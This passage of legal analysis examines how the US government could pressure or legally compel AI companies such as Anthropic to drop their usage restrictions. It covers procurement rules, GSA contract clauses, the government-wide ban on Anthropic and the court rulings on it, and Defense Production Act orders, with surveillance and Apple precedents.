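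An AI company might also object that the agency knew about its usage restrictions when it signed. In *Torncello v. United States* (1982), the Navy promised a firm its pest-control work, knowing that another supplier was cheaper, and then used the cheaper supplier. The court refused to let the Navy excuse this as a termination for convenience. But in *Krygoski Construction v. United States* (1996), the Federal Circuit limited that decision to cases in which the government never intended to keep its promise. The Department used Claude under the restrictions for months before objecting to them, so it plainly intended to perform at first.

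The government can drop a supplier even more easily by not renewing its contract. Many federal contracts run for a short initial period, and only the government can exercise the options to extend them. The trade publication FedScoop reported in mid-2026 that the government-wide deals under which federal employees used ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were about to expire. When a deal like that expires, an agency can stop buying without terminating a contract or giving a reason.

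The threat of non-renewal can also make a company accept new terms mid-contract. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts for other agencies to use and runs a large catalogue of pre-approved suppliers called the Multiple Award Schedule. It changes these suppliers' contracts through mass modifications, which they have 60 days to accept. Mondaq's *The GSA AI Clause Clock Is About To Start* (2026) warns that GSA can decline to extend the contract of a supplier that has not accepted, and that its officers rarely grant exceptions.

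### "All lawful uses" as purchasing policy

Hegseth's January memorandum turned the Department's demand on Anthropic into a general purchasing rule. Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he gave officials 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into the Department's AI contracts. The May agreements for "lawful operational use" suggest that the Department is applying the policy. Lin's ruling did not affect the memorandum, because Anthropic had challenged the ban, the boycott and the designation but not the purchasing rule.

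Under the rule, the Department has little need to exclude a company formally. If a solicitation lists "any lawful use" as a mandatory term, a company that keeps its usage restrictions cannot submit a valid bid, so the Department does not have to call the company a risk or criticise it in public.

A buyer can also ask for a model that rarely refuses requests. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported on records showing that the military asked for an AI tool with "minimal refusal rates". This requirement affects the model's training as well as the contract, and it looks like an ordinary performance standard, such as a maximum breakdown rate for trucks.

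A company could object that the "any lawful use" term restricts competition more than the Department's needs justify, but the objection would probably fail. The Department can evidently accept some limits, since it used Claude under the two disputed restrictions for more than a year and OpenAI's published contract rules out deliberate domestic surveillance. However, courts mostly let agencies define their own needs, and they defer even more to the military. The D.C. Circuit has also accepted the Department's worry that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

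A procedural objection might be more likely to succeed. Federal law generally requires an agency to publish a purchasing policy for comment before it takes effect, if the policy will significantly affect contractors. A bidder could object to a standard clause that the Department had imposed without this step. But the Department could then publish the clause, read the comments and adopt it anyway.

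A company that refused a contract term used to risk only losing the sale. Judge Henderson objected in her dissent that, after the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

### The General Services Administration's clause

GSA came close to adopting the same policy for civilian agencies. It published a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March, a week after the President's order. The clause would have given the government an irrevocable licence, for the length of the contract, to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". It also provided that the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's discretionary policies.

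The draft added that vendors would not have to retrain their models or alter the models' weights, the numerical settings that training produces. This seems to conflict with the ban on refusals, because many refusals come from training. A vendor might have complied by dropping its usage policy and switching off external filters while leaving the model unchanged. The draft also let an agency and a vendor agree on different licence terms for a particular order, so a company could still have tried to negotiate.

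Industry objected, and GSA published a new version in June. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, report that the new version dropped both the "any lawful" licence and the ban on refusals. The government could use the system only for the purposes and work described in the contract. In exchange, vendors lost the right to negotiate different terms for each order and now needed a contracting officer's written permission for them.

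GSA issued the final clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October. According to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, the clause covers new solicitations, and officers may add it to existing contracts. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* describes the changes since June and does not mention the "any lawful" licence returning, so GSA seems to have dropped it for now. GSA could still revive the licence, because the clause is a temporary departure from its regulations and a formal rulemaking will follow.

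The final clause still weakens a vendor's position. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), it overrides the vendor's own commercial agreements, which normally contain its usage policies. If an agency orders work that those policies forbid, the vendor may not be able to rely on them.

The government may also suspend use of a model "at any time", whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed its performance problems. There is a good case for the broader power because AI tools can behave unexpectedly, and Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, welcomed it for that reason in FedScoop's *'Hallelujah'*. But an agency annoyed by a vendor's refusal could also use it, and the vendor would have no contract termination to contest. Anex-Ries also thought that the clause's duty to prioritise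 accuracy and objectivity left officials "a little bit of room" to coerce a vendor.

### Three ways to challenge a purchasing decision

A company that thinks an agency has treated it unlawfully has to pick the right kind of case.

| Route | Forum | Deadline | What the company can win | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bid protest | The Government Accountability Office (GAO) or the Court of Federal Claims | For objections to a solicitation's terms, before bids are due. For most others at GAO, 10 days after learning of the problem | A corrected competition, and sometimes the cost of bidding | Terminations, most subcontracts, and purchases the company never tried to bid on |
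| Contract claim | The contracting officer, then a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims | Six years to file. After a denial, 90 days to appeal to a board or 12 months to sue | Money | New contracts, and penalties imposed by other agencies |
| Administrative Procedure Act suit | A federal district court | Usually six years | An order setting the action aside | Damages, claims that are really about a contract, and the President personally |

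Some details may change. In June 2026, the government proposed rewriting the regulations on terminations and protests, according to CGP's *Friday Flash* (2026), a newsletter for federal contractors.

A bid protest is the fastest legal challenge. GAO, which works for Congress, must decide a protest within 100 days. A prompt protest against an award normally pauses work on the contract, although the agency can override the pause for urgent reasons. GAO can only recommend a remedy, but agencies nearly always comply. The Court of Federal Claims can issue a binding order, but it must give due regard to national security. A company that objects to an "any lawful use" term must protest before bidding closes, not after it loses.

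Many AI companies cannot file bid protests because they reach the government through another company's platform, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov. In 2025, the full Federal Circuit held that only an actual or prospective bidder may protest. Percipient.ai, which sells image-analysis software, had argued that an intelligence agency and its main contractor ignored a law favouring existing commercial products. Percipient could not protest because it had not bid on the main contract and could not have performed all of it.

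Contract claims suit a company that wants payment for a cancelled contract. The company first takes its claim to the official who manages the contract, and may then appeal. The judges who hear these appeals will not order the agency to keep using a model, and the claim covers only the cancelled contract. It does not cover the company's losses if three other agencies stop buying at the same time, or if its largest private customer leaves in alarm.

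A company can seek the broadest court order under the Administrative Procedure Act, which Anthropic used in California. The Act's main limit is that a district court will not hear a contract claim presented as another kind of claim. The Supreme Court reinforced that limit in two emergency rulings in 2025 about cancelled federal grants. In the second, *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association*, a divided Court let a trial judge review the agency's guidance on what to fund but sent the claims over individual cancelled grants to the Court of Federal Claims.

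An AI company might similarly have to challenge a government-wide ban in one court and go to another to seek payment for the contracts it lost because of the ban. Anthropic avoided much of this difficulty by basing its claims on the Constitution and statutes rather than on its contracts. It still ended up in two courts because its Section 4713 case had to go to the D.C. Circuit.

### Prototype agreements outside the normal rules

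The Department often buys new technology through "other transactions", agreements that fall outside most procurement law. Congress created them to attract companies that would not accept the usual rules. Anthropic announced its July 2025 award as a prototype agreement of this kind. If the Department held a competition for a prototype and the prototype succeeds, the Department can move to full production without another competition.

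These agreements limit all the usual legal challenges. GAO will consider whether an agency should have used an ordinary contract instead, but it will not review how the agency chose the winner. Judges on the Court of Federal Claims disagree about whether they can hear these cases, so a company may spend months finding out which court has jurisdiction. In 2019 one judge declined to hear SpaceX's complaint about Air Force rocket agreements, ruling that they were not procurements, and the case moved to a district court in California, where SpaceX lost. In 2022 another judge accepted jurisdiction in *Hydraulics International v. United States* because the Army's prototype competition was meant to lead to a purchase.

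The standard termination and disputes clauses do not apply automatically either, so a company depends on the terms it negotiated. This can help a vendor with bargaining power, which could ask for a long notice period, a cancellation payment, or written confirmation that its usage restrictions are not grounds for termination. A start-up that badly wants its first military customer will probably accept the terms it is offered.

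An other transaction agreement is technically not a procurement, so a vendor might argue that Hegseth's January instruction does not cover it. That argument would do little to help the vendor, because the Department can insist on the term anyway.

### The government-wide ban

Agencies quickly obeyed President Trump's order of 27 February to stop using Anthropic's products. According to records reviewed by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, State Department officials passed on instructions to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to authorise a Claude model, and the agency that maintains nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders.

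Anthropic argued, among other things, that the ban violated 5 U.S.C. § 558(b), which forbids an agency to impose a sanction or issue an order unless it acts within its jurisdiction and "as authorized by law". The government replied that the agencies had only been doing "internal IT housekeeping" by choosing among optional AI tools. Lin disagreed, because many agencies had said they were carrying out the President's order, and Anthropic had lost each of them as a customer and could not seek their business again.

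She ruled for Anthropic under this statute against nine agencies: the Departments of War, State, Treasury, Energy and Homeland Security, GSA, the Office of Personnel Management, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Housing Finance Agency. The claim failed against five others, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, because the record did not show that they had made a final decision. Veterans Affairs had suspended Claude "until further guidance". Those five still lost on the constitutional claims, but an agency that wants to avoid a Section 558 claim now has a reason to call its ban temporary.

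Section 558(b) gave Anthropic less independent protection than the list of agencies suggests. Lin held that these orders were unauthorised because they violated the First Amendment and the Due Process Clause. She did not hold that agencies lack the power to stop using a product. If an appeals court reversed both constitutional holdings, her ruling under Section 558(b) would have no remaining basis.

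Anthropic also argued that the ban violated the separation of powers because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given the President power to issue it. It relied on *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills. Lin rejected the claim because, under *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), a complaint that the President exceeded his authority under a statute is not automatically a constitutional one, and Anthropic had mentioned four procurement statutes only in passing. Anthropic also had not shown that the President clearly exceeded his own constitutional authority.

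This was partly because Anthropic, as Lin noted, had not claimed a violation of any particular procurement statute. Another company could do so, for instance by arguing that a permanent ban on one supplier breaks the laws requiring open competition. But a President who manages the executive branch must have some power to tell agencies which software to use, and a court would be reluctant to say that he can never order them all to drop a product. The retaliation claim was easier to win because it challenged the reason for the order rather than the President's power to give it.

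### What the California order gives back

Lin's ruling stops the agencies from carrying out the President's order and makes Anthropic eligible for their business again. She set aside the designation and the boycott, and also granted an injunction because setting them aside would not have affected the President's order or prevented agencies from resuming the ban. The government objected that a court cannot issue a declaration against the President. Lin answered that he was not a party and that the relief was directed at the agencies carrying out his order. She also refused to delay the injunction for seven days, because the government had been under her preliminary injunction for more than five months and had identified no harm from it.

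The order does not require anyone to buy Claude, and an analysis of the ruling by Mondaq (2026) pointed out that it does not require contractors to come back either. By August many contractors had rebuilt their internal tools around other models, and some had made commitments to replacement vendors. GSA had removed Anthropic from its Schedule and from USAi, its AI service for agencies. A contractor that has already paid to switch once may see little reason to pay to switch back, regardless of how a court rules on the reason for the first switch.

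The Section 4713 exclusion still keeps Claude out of the Department's work, as National Law Review explains, so the California order matters most at civilian agencies and in defence contractors' private business.

Civilian agencies also remain free to choose products for ordinary reasons such as price. The Treasury could lawfully pick Gemini over Claude next year if Gemini cost less. If it picked Gemini because officials remembered the President's post, it would violate the injunction, but the paperwork may look the same. Anthropic would have to prove the Treasury's reason, probably from internal emails it has not seen. In February, by contrast, agencies announced their reason on social media.

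### Pressure that leaves little record

Officials can also hurt a company without changing its contracts, most clearly by withholding the security clearances that people need for classified work. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a labourer at a submarine base lost his job after the Navy denied him a clearance. The Supreme Court held that the board hearing his appeal could not review whether the denial was justified. It reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance and that the executive branch is responsible for predicting who can be trusted with secrets.

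*Egan* concerned a statute, and in *Webster v. Doe*, decided the same year, the Court allowed a dismissed CIA employee to bring constitutional claims. Judges still disagree about whether a person can sue over a clearance denied in retaliation for speech, and the law firms' appeals may settle the question in Washington. A delayed clearance may hurt an AI company as much as a denied one. The vetting for Anthropic's facility clearance took 18 months. A rival that waited that long would miss several generations of models, and an official could explain the wait by asking for more documents.

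The government can also put pressure on a company by delaying a licence or authorisation it needs. A company may need an export licence to offer a model abroad, or a federal security authorisation before agencies can use its cloud service. Courts can order an agency to act on an application it has unreasonably delayed, but such cases are slow. Delays to export licences are harder to challenge because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most of these licensing decisions from review under the Administrative Procedure Act. The company can still bring a constitutional claim if it can prove the reason for the delay.

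Investigations are expensive and damage a company's reputation even if they find nothing. A company that sues over a retaliatory prosecution generally has to show that the charge lacked probable cause, under *Hartman v. Moore* (2006). This is hard for any large business, because investigators who look long enough will often find some violation. Officials can also use the prospect of prosecution as pressure, as the President did openly in February when he threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences.

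Courts sometimes step in earlier. In *Media Matters for America v. Paxton* (2025), the D.C. Circuit upheld an order blocking the Texas attorney general's demand for documents from a media watchdog, because the demand was probably retaliation for its reporting. But the attorney general had announced his investigation in a press release that attacked the group. If an official makes no such public attack, a company may have to rely on public-records requests, which are slow and do not reach classified material. The news site The Intercept had to sue to obtain records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, as Biddle (2026) reported in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

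## Orders a company must obey or contest in court

Refusing a binding order can be a crime, whereas a company that turns down a buyer has not broken the law, though it may lose far more than the sale, as Anthropic did. A company that objects to an order has to find an exception in the law behind it or persuade a judge to set it aside, and may have to obey while the judge decides.

In February 2026 Hegseth threatened Anthropic with such an order under the Defense Production Act. By the end of that week, according to Lawfare, the administration had apparently dropped the threat in favour of the designation and the government-wide ban. So no court has ruled on whether the Act can make an AI company give up its usage restrictions. Rulings on phone and internet companies that refused surveillance orders are the best guide to what an AI company could expect.

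### Rated orders under the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to direct American industry during the Korean War. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of power in Title I of the Act. The President can require companies to accept defence contracts and perform them before other work. He can also allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary or appropriate for national defence.

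The government uses the priority power constantly, through rated orders. An order is rated if it carries a priority code, a delivery date and a statement that it is for national defence. The supplier must fill it ahead of ordinary work and pass the rating on to its own suppliers. If Anthropic needed more computing capacity to fill a rated order, it would have to send a rated order to its cloud provider.

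Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders*, a company must accept every rated order unless an exception applies. It may not charge more, or impose different terms, than it would for a comparable ordinary order. The exceptions are in 15 C.F.R. § 700.13. The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) allows a supplier that treats its customers alike to reject a rated order if:

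- the buyer will not or cannot meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale or payment";
- the order is for an item the company does not supply or a service it does not perform;
- the company makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years;
- the buyer is a private firm that makes the item itself; or
- filling the order would break another rule or order that the Commerce Department has issued under the Act.

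These exceptions apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce", the department that runs the system for most industrial products. The Secretary of War would therefore need the Commerce Secretary's help to override them, which is a small obstacle when both serve in the same administration.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Violations, penalties, and remedies* gives the maximum penalty for a wilful violation as a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. The fine is negligible for a company the size of Anthropic, but its executives would take the prison term seriously. The government can also ask a court for an injunction, and a judge can impose much larger fines on a company that defies one.

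A company can ask Commerce for an exception because of hardship, but it must normally keep complying while Commerce considers the request. Rozenshtein, citing the legal researcher Charlie Bullock, thinks an AI company would most likely comply under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order. A judge can sometimes grant one within days.

### An order for a model without usage restrictions

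If the Department sent Anthropic a rated order for Claude on "all lawful uses" terms, the order would change the contract but not the model.

The government would argue that it is ordering the same product on different terms, because Claude's weights and abilities would be identical. Anthropic's own evidence in the California case supports this argument. The company established that its usage policy for military work was "a purely contractual limit", as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described it. That fact helped Anthropic show that it could not sabotage a deployed model, but in a case about a rated order, it would help the government show that the restrictions are not part of the product.

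Anthropic would answer that the restrictions help define the service it sells and that nobody can buy an unrestricted version, so the order is for something it does not supply. The government would have its own trouble disputing this consistently, because it persuaded the D.C. Circuit that Anthropic builds its restrictions into Claude.

The exception for regular terms of sale looks more promising for Anthropic. The company had always imposed the two disputed restrictions on the Department, whose terms were already looser than those for ordinary customers. The duty not to discriminate against rated orders requires terms as good as other customers get, not better ones. The government could reply that "terms of sale" covers only price, payment and delivery, not what the buyer does afterwards. But a software company sells permission to use its product, so limits on use are about as basic a term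 as price. Anthropic has the better argument on this exception, though Commerce can override the exception.

If Commerce did override it, a court would have to decide whether the Act itself allows the government to rewrite a supplier's terms. Anthropic could point out that the Act forbids suppliers to give rated orders worse terms than comparable unrated orders, which seems to imply that the government will buy on the same terms as other customers.

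The government might avoid the exceptions by using the allocation power, which is worded very broadly. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Mandatory acceptance of an allocation order* requires a company to accept and comply with every such order, except as that section specifies. Bullock thinks neither side's argument is "a slam dunk", while Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation language arguably favours the government.

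But allocation is meant for shortages. The government used it to ration aluminium and copper in the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. Commerce's regulations reserve it for cases in which rated orders cannot secure enough supply, or would badly disrupt it. Claude is not scarce in that sense, because the Department was already using it and wanted permission for more uses. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court whose work Rozenshtein draws on, found that the government had barely used this power since the Korean War, so it is hard to predict how a court would interpret it. A judge who reads statutes as literally as the D.C. Circuit majority read "manipulate" would probably side with the government.

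The Act also requires the President to make formal findings, but only when he controls the general distribution of a material in the marketplace, so an order about one company's contract may not need them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), he must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. It would be hard to make those findings about Claude.

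### An order for a retrained model

The Department could go further and order Anthropic to train a version of Claude that no longer refuses certain military tasks. A retrained model looks much more like a product the company does not supply.

The government can reply that the Act's definition of "services" includes work needed to develop a "critical technology item", which arguably covers retraining a model. According to Baker, the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security also hold that the government can make companies accept contracts for things they do not ordinarily make. Baker thinks Congress should have stated this power clearly if it meant to grant it, and Congress did not.

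Anthropic's past work weakens its position a little. It already trains Claude Gov for national-security customers, and it helped the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention with requests that Claude had refused. The government could argue that Anthropic already provides the service of adapting models for federal users. Anthropic would answer that it has only adapted models to its own safety standards, and that doing so does not commit it to a different kind of work.

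Rozenshtein adds that under the major questions doctrine, courts are sceptical when an agency claims vast power from ambiguous wording. The doctrine is less useful against the Defense Production Act than against most statutes, because Congress plainly meant to let the President give orders to industry. It becomes more useful the further an order goes beyond requiring a company to supply an existing product sooner.

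A company ordered to retrain its model could also raise a constitutional objection without proving retaliation. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE, 2026) argues that Claude's safeguards are protected expression. If a court agreed, an order to retrain Claude would be compelled speech, which the First Amendment usually forbids whatever the government's motive. Rozenshtein calls the question unsettled.

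The government would face practical difficulties even if it won. The Act's priority power excludes "contracts of employment", so an order would bind Anthropic but could not stop its engineers from resigning. A judge would also find it hard to tell whether a disappointing model resulted from bad faith or a difficult technical problem.

Rozenshtein argues that a credible threat might be enough to change a company's behaviour, so the Department did not need to win any of these arguments. Anthropic did not give in, but it had other customers and ample money. A smaller developer might not want to wait for a court to interpret the Act while its directors face prosecution.

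### Whether the Act is in force

The Defense Production Act is in force until 11 December 2026. Most earlier versions also had end dates, and Congress has been extending the current one a few months at a time. Most of the Act's powers lapsed in October 2025 and were restored in November. Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records an extension from January to 30 September 2026. A spending law then extended the Act to 11 December, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) contains the relevant section. National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026) reports that the President signed that law on 2 September.

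Congress will probably extend the Act again, since government funding and several other laws expire on the same day. In late October, Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) listed one likely outcome as another short funding extension with add-ons for expiring programmes.

A lapse would only partly protect an AI company. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, agencies could not issue new rated contracts or add ratings to unrated ones, but they could arguably still place rated orders, which are binding, under contracts that already carried a rating.

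A House bill would narrow Title I and extend the Act to 2031. Under the bill, the President could use the priority power only in a national emergency he had declared, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026, but as of August the Senate had no matching bill, according to the Congressional Research Service. The new condition might not restrain a President much, because presidents often declare national emergencies and keep many in force for years.

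### A presidential order without a statute

If the Act lapsed or a court read it narrowly, the President could not rely on his office alone to order an AI company to supply its model. The main precedent is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman feared that an imminent steelworkers' strike would leave the army short of weapons, so he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The owners sued, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled against Truman, six to three.

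Justice Hugo Black wrote that the President's power to order the seizure of the steel mills had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither authorized Truman's order. In 1947, Congress had considered letting the government seize plants to stop strikes and had decided against it. Being commander-in-chief did not give Truman control over private industry at home, even in wartime.

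In 1952, the Defense Production Act let the government requisition property, but Truman did not use that power because his lawyers considered the procedure too cumbersome for the crisis. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress let the requisition power expire in 1953. The Act therefore no longer gives the government a general power to seize a company's model weights, however broadly a court reads the power to place orders.

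Under *Youngstown*, the President can still use powers that Congress has granted. The Selective Service Act, for example, lets him place compulsory orders for military goods and take over the plant of a company that refuses. That power would remain if the Defense Production Act expired. But it covers only "articles or materials" that Congress has authorised agencies to buy exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons programme, and a general-purpose AI service does not clearly fit that description.

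### Surveillance directives under Section 702

Surveillance law has a more developed procedure for refusing. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, covers surveillance of foreigners outside the United States whose communications pass through American companies. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the general rules for this surveillance but not each target. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence then send companies written directives requiring the "information, facilities, or assistance" needed to collect the communications.

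The company has a statutory right to ask the court to change the directive or set it aside. A judge must decide within five days whether the objection deserves a full hearing and, if it does, should normally rule within 30 days. A company that simply refuses does not immediately commit a crime. The government has to ask the court for an order, and the company risks punishment for contempt only if it disobeys that order. Either side can appeal to a special review court and then ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

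When a company complies with a directive, the government pays it the prevailing rate for its help. The company is also immune from lawsuits over that help, so its customers cannot sue it for giving the government their messages.

An AI developer that stores users' conversations would probably have to obey a Section 702 directive for a foreign target's chats. It could not refuse by citing its usage policy against surveillance, because a contract with customers does not override a statute. But the government could use the directive only to get help with collecting communications. Section 702 does not clearly let the government demand a developer's model to analyse information that agencies have already collected, which is closer to what Anthropic refused.

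Companies occasionally win these cases, but the government can then ask Congress for a broader law. In 2022 the surveillance court ruled that one company, whose name is still officially secret, was not the kind of provider that had to obey a directive. The review court agreed in 2023 and left it to Congress to decide whether the definition was too narrow. In 2024 Congress widened the definition to cover many businesses with access to equipment that carries or stores communications.

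### Yahoo's secret challenge

In November 2007, under the temporary law that preceded Section 702, the government issued directives telling Yahoo to hand over certain foreign users' communications without individual warrants. Yahoo refused because it thought this violated the Fourth Amendment, and the government asked the surveillance court to compel it to comply.

The court ruled for the government in April 2008. Yahoo appealed and asked to delay complying until the appeal was over, but the court refused. The government then asked for fines of $250,000 a day, doubling every week. Yahoo began complying on 12 May while it continued its appeal, which it lost on 22 August. If the fines had run between those dates, they would have passed $28 billion, about four times the company's annual revenue.

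The review court held that Yahoo could raise its customers' Fourth Amendment rights, but that the surveillance was reasonable and needed no warrant. Yahoo's lawyers had argued the case without seeing some of the classified material that the judges saw. In 2009 the court published a censored opinion that did not name Yahoo. The company could not publicly confirm its role until 2013, after the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents about the surveillance.

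Yahoo received a real hearing, and it refused for about five months before it faced a serious penalty. An AI company given a rated order could not safely do the same, because wilful refusal is itself a crime under the Defense Production Act. But a rated order is not automatically secret. Anthropic could rally employees, trade groups and former officials, while Yahoo could not tell its own customers that it was defending them.

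### Qwest and Joseph Nacchio

The phone company Qwest refused a government request that was not backed by a statute or court order. After the September 2001 attacks, the National Security Agency asked several phone companies for customers' call records. In 2006, a lawyer for Qwest's former chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, said that Nacchio had asked whether the agency had a warrant or other legal process, and had refused when he learned that it did not and apparently did not want to get one. Qwest kept refusing until he left in June 2002.

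Prosecutors charged Nacchio with insider trading for selling Qwest shares in 2001 when he knew the company was likely to miss its revenue targets. In court papers that became public in October 2007, he said he had expected large secret government contracts. He also said that Qwest lost expected work because he declined a request he thought illegal, which the agency had made at a meeting in February 2001, more than six months before the attacks.

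Nacchio's claim is unproven. The jury that convicted him in April 2007 did not hear it, and no court has found that the agency made the request as he described it or withheld contracts because he refused. He had an obvious reason to say he had expected the contracts, because it would have helped his defence. The evidence that could settle the matter is largely classified.

Even if Nacchio was right, Qwest would have struggled to win a case against the government. It had no right to contracts it had not yet won. It had also refused privately, so it had little speech to support a retaliation claim. An AI company that privately declines a classified request today would have similar problems, and if it then lost a bid, it might never learn why.

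### Apple and the power to demand new software

In February 2016 a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to help the FBI open an iPhone used by one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. Apple did not have the passcode. The order required it to write software that would turn off the phone's protections, including a feature that could erase its data after ten wrong guesses. Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks.

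The government relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to support their jurisdiction. In *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977), the Supreme Court had used the Act to make a phone company help install a device that recorded dialled numbers. The Court considered how closely the company was connected to the matter, how heavy the burden was, and whether the government needed the help. Apple argued that writing software to defeat its own security would be a much greater burden and would endanger other customers. It also argued that computer code is speech, so the order would force it to express something it opposed.

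The case ended without a ruling. The FBI paid an outside firm to open the phone and dropped its request the following month. A 2018 report by the Justice Department's inspector general found that a vendor was close to a solution when the government went to court, which suggests the government needed Apple less than it had thought.

Apple did win a ruling in a separate drug case in New York. Magistrate Judge James Orenstein refused to order Apple to unlock a phone because he concluded that the government wanted a power that "Congress chose not to confer" (quoted in Rozenshtein). The ruling does not bind other courts, and the government dropped its appeal when someone gave it the passcode.

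An AI company could cite these cases against an order to retrain a model, since that order would also force a company to build something that undoes its own safeguards. But Rozenshtein points out that the All Writs Act only fills gaps in other laws, while the Defense Production Act expressly lets the government compel production. The government would start from a stronger position against Anthropic than it had against Apple. The more useful lesson may be that engineers can refuse to do the work. According to the *New York Times*, some of Apple's engineers said they might resign rather than write the software, and AI researchers with plenty of other job offers could easily do the same.

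### What the 1994 wiretap law leaves to companies

Orenstein relied partly on the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA). By the early 1990s, the FBI feared that digital phone networks would make wiretaps impossible. Congress required phone companies to build networks that could isolate a suspect's calls and deliver them to the police with a court's authorisation. Regulators extended the law to broadband and many internet phone services in 2005. A court can fine a company up to $10,000 a day for not complying.

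In return, Congress let the companies design their own systems. CALEA does not authorise law enforcement "to require any specific design of equipment, facilities, services, features, or system configurations", or to stop a company from adopting a feature. It exempts "information services" from its wiretapping requirements, and Orenstein thought Apple probably fell within that exemption. CALEA also does not require a phone company to decrypt a customer's messages unless the company supplied the encryption and holds the key.

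The CALEA provision protects design choices that Congress has not regulated, which is roughly the protection an AI company would want for its training. However, it limits only what law enforcement agencies can demand under CALEA. It does not prevent other laws from requiring design changes, as the government argued against Apple. It would not bind the Department of War if the Department used the Defense Production Act. An AI company could cite CALEA only as evidence that Congress knows how to require access to a system without letting officials redesign it.

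### Immunity for companies that comply

Congress has protected companies that help the government much more generously than companies that refuse. The clearest example is its treatment of the phone companies that cooperated with government surveillance after 2001. When newspapers revealed the surveillance in 2005 and 2006, customers filed about 40 lawsuits, with possible damages in the billions of dollars. The law already protected a company that acted on a court order or on the attorney general's written certification that no warrant was needed, but the customers alleged that AT&T and others had helped without proper authority.

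Congress gave those companies retroactive immunity in July 2008, in the same act that created Section 702. A judge had to dismiss a case if the attorney general certified, with substantial evidence, that the company had been assured in writing that the President had authorised the programme and that officials had found it lawful. The judge did not have to decide whether the programme was lawful. A federal judge in San Francisco dismissed most of the cases in 2009, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the immunity in 2011.

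The Senate Intelligence Committee thought this was fair because the companies had acted in good faith during an emergency and could not investigate secret programmes. It also feared that companies would stop cooperating if good faith did not protect them. The argument has some force, but Nacchio's lawyer said that Qwest had asked for legal process and refused to cooperate without it. Since 2008, a company lawyer who advises caution has a weaker argument, because the customers' lawsuits that might have punished compliance are gone.

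Qwest received nothing comparable. It had less need of immunity from customer lawsuits because it had kept customers' records private, but it risked losing government business, and the 2008 act did not protect against that. The right to challenge a directive in court is valuable, but it does not guarantee that agencies will keep buying from the company afterwards.

The Defense Production Act is lopsided in the same way. Under 50 U.S.C. § 4557, no one is liable for damages or penalties for anything "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with an order under the Act, even if a court later declares the order invalid. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists this clause among the few parts of the Act that never expire. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), a federal appeals court extended similar protection to an aircraft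 maker that had delayed airline deliveries because officials informally asked it to put military work first.

In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the clause gives a company a defence in court but does not promise to cover its costs. Two chemical companies had made the herbicide Agent Orange under government orders and later paid to settle lawsuits by Vietnam veterans. The Court ruled that the government did not have to reimburse them.

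Even so, the clause would give an AI company more protection if it waited for an order. If Anthropic had signed the "all lawful uses" term in February and an unrestricted Claude had then helped to kill the wrong people, Anthropic could not have claimed this immunity when their families sued, though it might have had other defences available to military contractors. If it had supplied the same model under a rated order, it could have claimed the immunity even if the order was unlawful. A company that refused the order would not have this immunity, and if its lawyers had misjudged the exceptions, it would have to argue that its violation was not wilful.

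## Laws that already protect refusal: health-care conscience and whistleblower statutes

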